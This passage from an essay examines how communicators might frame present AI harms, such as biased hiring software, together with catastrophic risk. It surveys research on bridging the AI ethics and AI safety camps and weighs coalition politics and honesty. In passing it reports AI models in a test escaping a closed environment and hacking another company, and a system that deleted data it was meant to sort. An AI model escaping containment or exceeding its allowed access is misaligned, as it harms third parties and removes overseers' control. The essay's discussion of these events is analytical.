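A fourth strategy is to blame both kinds of risk on the same causes. Bristow and colleagues list competition between companies, weak accountability and the difficulty of controlling AI as causes that concern both camps. Competition might lead one company to release a biased product without checking it, and another to cut short its tests of a model that could evade control. Focusing on competition gives the audience a single problem to solve, but the speaker has to show that it matters in both cases.

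### Three forms of both/and framing

A communicator who presents both kinds of risk still has to decide how to connect them. For example, a communicator might report that Amazon's hiring algorithm marked down women because it had learned from records of mostly male hires. The same communicator might add that in 2026, models OpenAI was testing escaped a closed environment and hacked another company, and that some scientists believe a more capable system could escape human control for good. These three facts can support three quite different messages.

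| Form | Example | What the speaker has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Plain list | AI has discriminated against women and hacked a company. It could also escape human control and kill millions. We should take all of this seriously. | Each claim is true |
| Causal account | Amazon wanted good applicants and got software that preferred men. OpenAI wanted to test its models, and they hacked a company. Developers can't reliably make AI do what they intend, and in a more powerful system that failure could kill millions. | The failures share a cause, the cause will persist as AI improves, and people could not correct the failure in time |
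| Shared remedy | Independent testers could catch bias before a company uses hiring software, and check whether a new model can escape. The law should require those tests. | Testers can detect both problems, and someone will have to act on what they find |

The list requires the least proof, but it gives people who doubt the danger of catastrophe no reason to change their minds. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to compare arguments about AI from guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. On existential risk, optimists and pessimists disagreed about what would happen and what would cause it, but seldom about current facts. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, agreed on the state of the technology and on how bad extinction would be, but disagreed about how quickly AI would become more capable and whether people could recover from its failures.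 More examples of biased software would not settle that argument. Podcast guests are not typical of the public, but a doubtful reader may well want answers to the same questions.

The causal account is an attempt to answer them, but the Amazon example is its weak point. The software reproduced a pattern in its data without resisting anyone, and a company can stop using such a tool. The OpenAI incident is a closer match. Tokson and colleagues give another example, a system trained to sort data quickly that deleted the data instead. But even a close resemblance doesn't prove that later failures will be worse. LeCun argues that people have always developed countermeasures after technological breakthroughs. Yampolskiy replies that nobody gets a second chance after extinction. A speaker who uses the causal account has to explain why the usual process of learning from mistakes would fail this time.

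The shared remedy needs much less agreement. Someone who finds extinction absurd can support independent testing because they want fair hiring. Tokson and colleagues give the example of red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. It can reveal offensive output, but also how easily people can manipulate a model and how much dangerous information it contains. The two risks will often need different tests, since a test for discrimination won't show whether a model can break out of a closed environment, but they share a law, a budget and an inspector with the right to see the model.

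### The academic case for working together

Researchers were arguing for cooperation between the two camps well before the open letters of 2023. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, called it a mistake to treat the two sets of concerns as disconnected. They argued that policies and research directions chosen now could affect what happens with much more powerful AI, and that people working on immediate problems could use the long-term camp's forecasts and contingency planning.

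Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, went further and questioned the division itself. They found that "near-term" and "long-term" mixed up four things:

- **Capabilities:** whether the concern is about current AI or much more advanced systems.
- **Impacts:** whether the effects are immediate or far in the future.
- **Certainty:** how well people understand the problem.
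- **Extremity:** how large the harm could be.

A current algorithm that makes inequality permanent would combine present capabilities with a long-term impact, so neither label fits it. The labels also cause misunderstandings. For example, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI with a survey suggesting that experts did not expect it soon. Two other researchers pointed out that Bostrom's argument did not depend on it arriving soon.

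Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed that the camps agree on particular policies without first agreeing on the reasons, which lawyers call an incompletely theorised agreement. A civil rights group might support algorithm audits to expose discrimination, while a group worried about extinction might support them so that governments learn how to inspect AI. The agreement has to name a specific rule because the two sides could interpret a phrase like "responsible AI" differently. Sætra and Danaher, who cite the proposal, see a chance, "perhaps slim", that even the harshest critics of extinction talk would cooperate on audits or on banning military uses of AI.

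Sætra and Danaher suggest borrowing from corporate risk management, which estimates each danger's likelihood and impact and then decides whether to tolerate it, reduce it, pass it to someone else or stop the activity that causes it. A chemical company can prepare for a spill this year and also for the end of its carbon-intensive business, without its executives dismissing either concern as a distraction. This approach works less well when people disagree about the likelihoods, as they do about extinction. Sætra and Danaher also acknowledge that some critics regard the choice of which risks to assess as political, and would not accept a neutral-looking chart of likelihood and impact.

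These proposals seem to have had little effect on research. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) examined 3,555 papers, about half on AI ethics and half on AI safety. They used a language model to score how far each paper engaged with the other field and combined the two fields' concerns. By this measure, 95.4% of the papers were disengaged. Of the rest, 72 placed the two fields' concerns side by side without much discussion, 59 tried to connect them, and 32 attacked the other field's position.

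Open hostility is therefore rare in research papers, though it may not be on social media. Disengagement isn't necessarily a failure, since a paper on detecting unusual data has little reason to mention wrongful arrests. The scores are rough. The researchers' own ratings of a sample agreed only modestly with the model's at first, and agreement improved after they read the model's explanations and revised some of their ratings.

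Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh find neglected common ground between AI safety and AI ethics. Among the papers that connected the two fields, 13 of the 38 from AI safety discussed public oversight, including auditing and incident reporting, but only one of the 21 from AI ethics did. Papers that discussed races between developers largely agreed that competition undermines precautions. This supports presenting competition as a shared cause of catastrophic risk and present harms, and oversight as a shared remedy. However, it shows only that researchers could agree on these points, not that the public would find them persuasive.

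*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes a fear among critics of AI safety of "deferred justice", in which fairness has to wait until future risks have been dealt with. Any joint campaign would have to address this fear. A leaflet that describes biased policing and then asks only for research on superintelligence would confirm it.

### Objections to a joint message

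#### Present harms as bait

Soares's charge of dishonesty applies to campaigners who hide one concern behind another. A campaigner might want to slow the development of superintelligence but think data centres use a trivial amount of water. If she tells residents of a dry town that AI will drain their wells, she deceives them about the water and about her motives. If she thinks the water shortage is serious, and readily admits that extinction worries her more, she is only choosing which concern to raise first. Soares accepts that job losses and bioterrorism are problems in their own right, and that pointing out how issues overlap can build support.

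Communicators can also use the risk of extinction to draw people in. Tokson and colleagues argue that acknowledging catastrophic risk can bring money and political momentum to AI regulation, and win over people who don't normally care about privacy or discrimination. They can make this appeal honestly because they take the risk seriously, unlike a privacy campaigner who privately dismissed it.

#### Different degrees of certainty

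A message that covers both present harms and catastrophic risk can make them seem equally certain. Researchers can count how many women a hiring tool rejects, but they have no past extinctions from AI to study. "AI discriminates, deceives and will destroy us" states all three claims with the same confidence. An honest version would say that hiring software has discriminated against women. It would add that nobody knows whether AI will escape human control, but many scientists think the chance is too high to ignore.

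Present harms can also be uncertain, as the mixed evidence on job losses shows. Speakers can use Prunkl and Whittlestone's distinction between certainty and extremity to call extinction extremely bad without implying that it is likely.

#### Remedies that help with only one risk

Some safeguards help with one problem and make another worse. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite research in which methods for reducing toxic language biased a model's predictions against marginalised groups. Tokson and colleagues see little reason to think that addressing one category of AI risk will hinder work on another, but that seems too optimistic as a general rule. Communicators would do better to say which measures help with both present harms and catastrophic risks.

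Soares's objection is harder to answer. If nobody can control superintelligence, testing it for dangerous behaviour won't make it safe, and governments would have to stop companies from building it. A campaigner who believes this can still support independent testing, but would mislead people by presenting it as enough. Modest remedies that address both present harms and catastrophic risk are the easiest to agree on, but they may be inadequate for the catastrophic risk.

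#### Coalitions and party politics

Combining risks brings in people with different grievances, which worries some supporters of AI safety. Leicht argued in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025) that a mass movement needs a simple, lasting demand, while good AI policy keeps changing with the technology. A movement built around pausing at the level of GPT-4 would already have been out of date. Road safety campaigners can count deaths and change their demands when the numbers stop falling, but AI safety campaigners have no comparable measure of extinction risk. Supporters angry about technology companies or the environment might then take over the movement.

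Leicht also fears that politicians would dismiss sincere public concern as manufactured. In 2025, 99 senators voted down a proposed ban on state AI laws, and Leicht thinks public opposition influenced the vote because it looked spontaneous. Leicht therefore prefers narrow groups that speak for a particular constituency, such as Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on legislation against child sexual abuse material.

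Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports a different view, from Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab. Climate groups disagree about a great deal, she says, but a shared goal of slowing warming holds them together. Striking screenwriters, opponents of data centres and researchers worried about superintelligence lack a shared goal. PauseAI US, which campaigns for a pause in developing the most advanced AI, tries to supply one by welcoming people with any concern about AI if they support its proposed solutions. This condition gives newcomers less room to change the group's aims, but it also commits the group to the kind of fixed demand that Leicht warns about.

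Opponents of data centres are already winning local votes, so campaigners on catastrophic risk now have to decide whether to join an existing popular movement, not only whether to build one. Leicht's warning about losing control of the message applies at least as strongly to joining.

A joint message could also become more partisan depending on which present harm it includes. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US told Transformer that the group must avoid the kind of polarisation seen over climate change. Democrats and Republicans differ much more over AI's effect on the environment than over its effect on privacy, so a message that pairs extinction with data centres' emissions may sound more left-wing than one that pairs it with surveillance. But environmental harm was the most motivating subject in the British trial, so campaigners may have to choose between the harm that most motivates supporters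 and the one that puts off the fewest opponents.

Bristow and colleagues see value in "surprising validators", people whose views cut across the usual groups and who help each side understand the other. For example, a conservative pastor and a civil rights lawyer could jointly call for independent testing, each giving a different reason. The audience would hear about both risks without either speaker having to exaggerate.

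### Where honesty and persuasion come apart

Whether a message is honest depends on what the speaker believes and can support, not on how the audience responds. A scientist who thinks extinction is the greatest danger may honestly say so even if it persuades hardly anyone. She doesn't have to mention it every time she discusses AI, any more than a cancer specialist has to mention heart disease. But if she asks voters to ban superintelligence and talks only about deepfakes, she is hiding her reason for the ban.

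True stories can also mislead. The Hugging Face incident impressed the Engagious focus groups, and a campaigner might make it more frightening by leaving out that the immediate damage was limited. The incident doesn't show that the models wanted power or that a later one will kill anyone. An invented story can be more honest than a true one that leaves out such facts, if the writer says it is invented.

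Explaining a causal link between the risks may be both the most persuasive way to connect them and the hardest to justify. Such an explanation may have helped the smoking and COVID-19 message, but to do the same for AI, a speaker would need evidence that biased hiring software and a loss of control have the same cause. Without that evidence, an honest speaker can only point to a shared remedy or simply list the risks.
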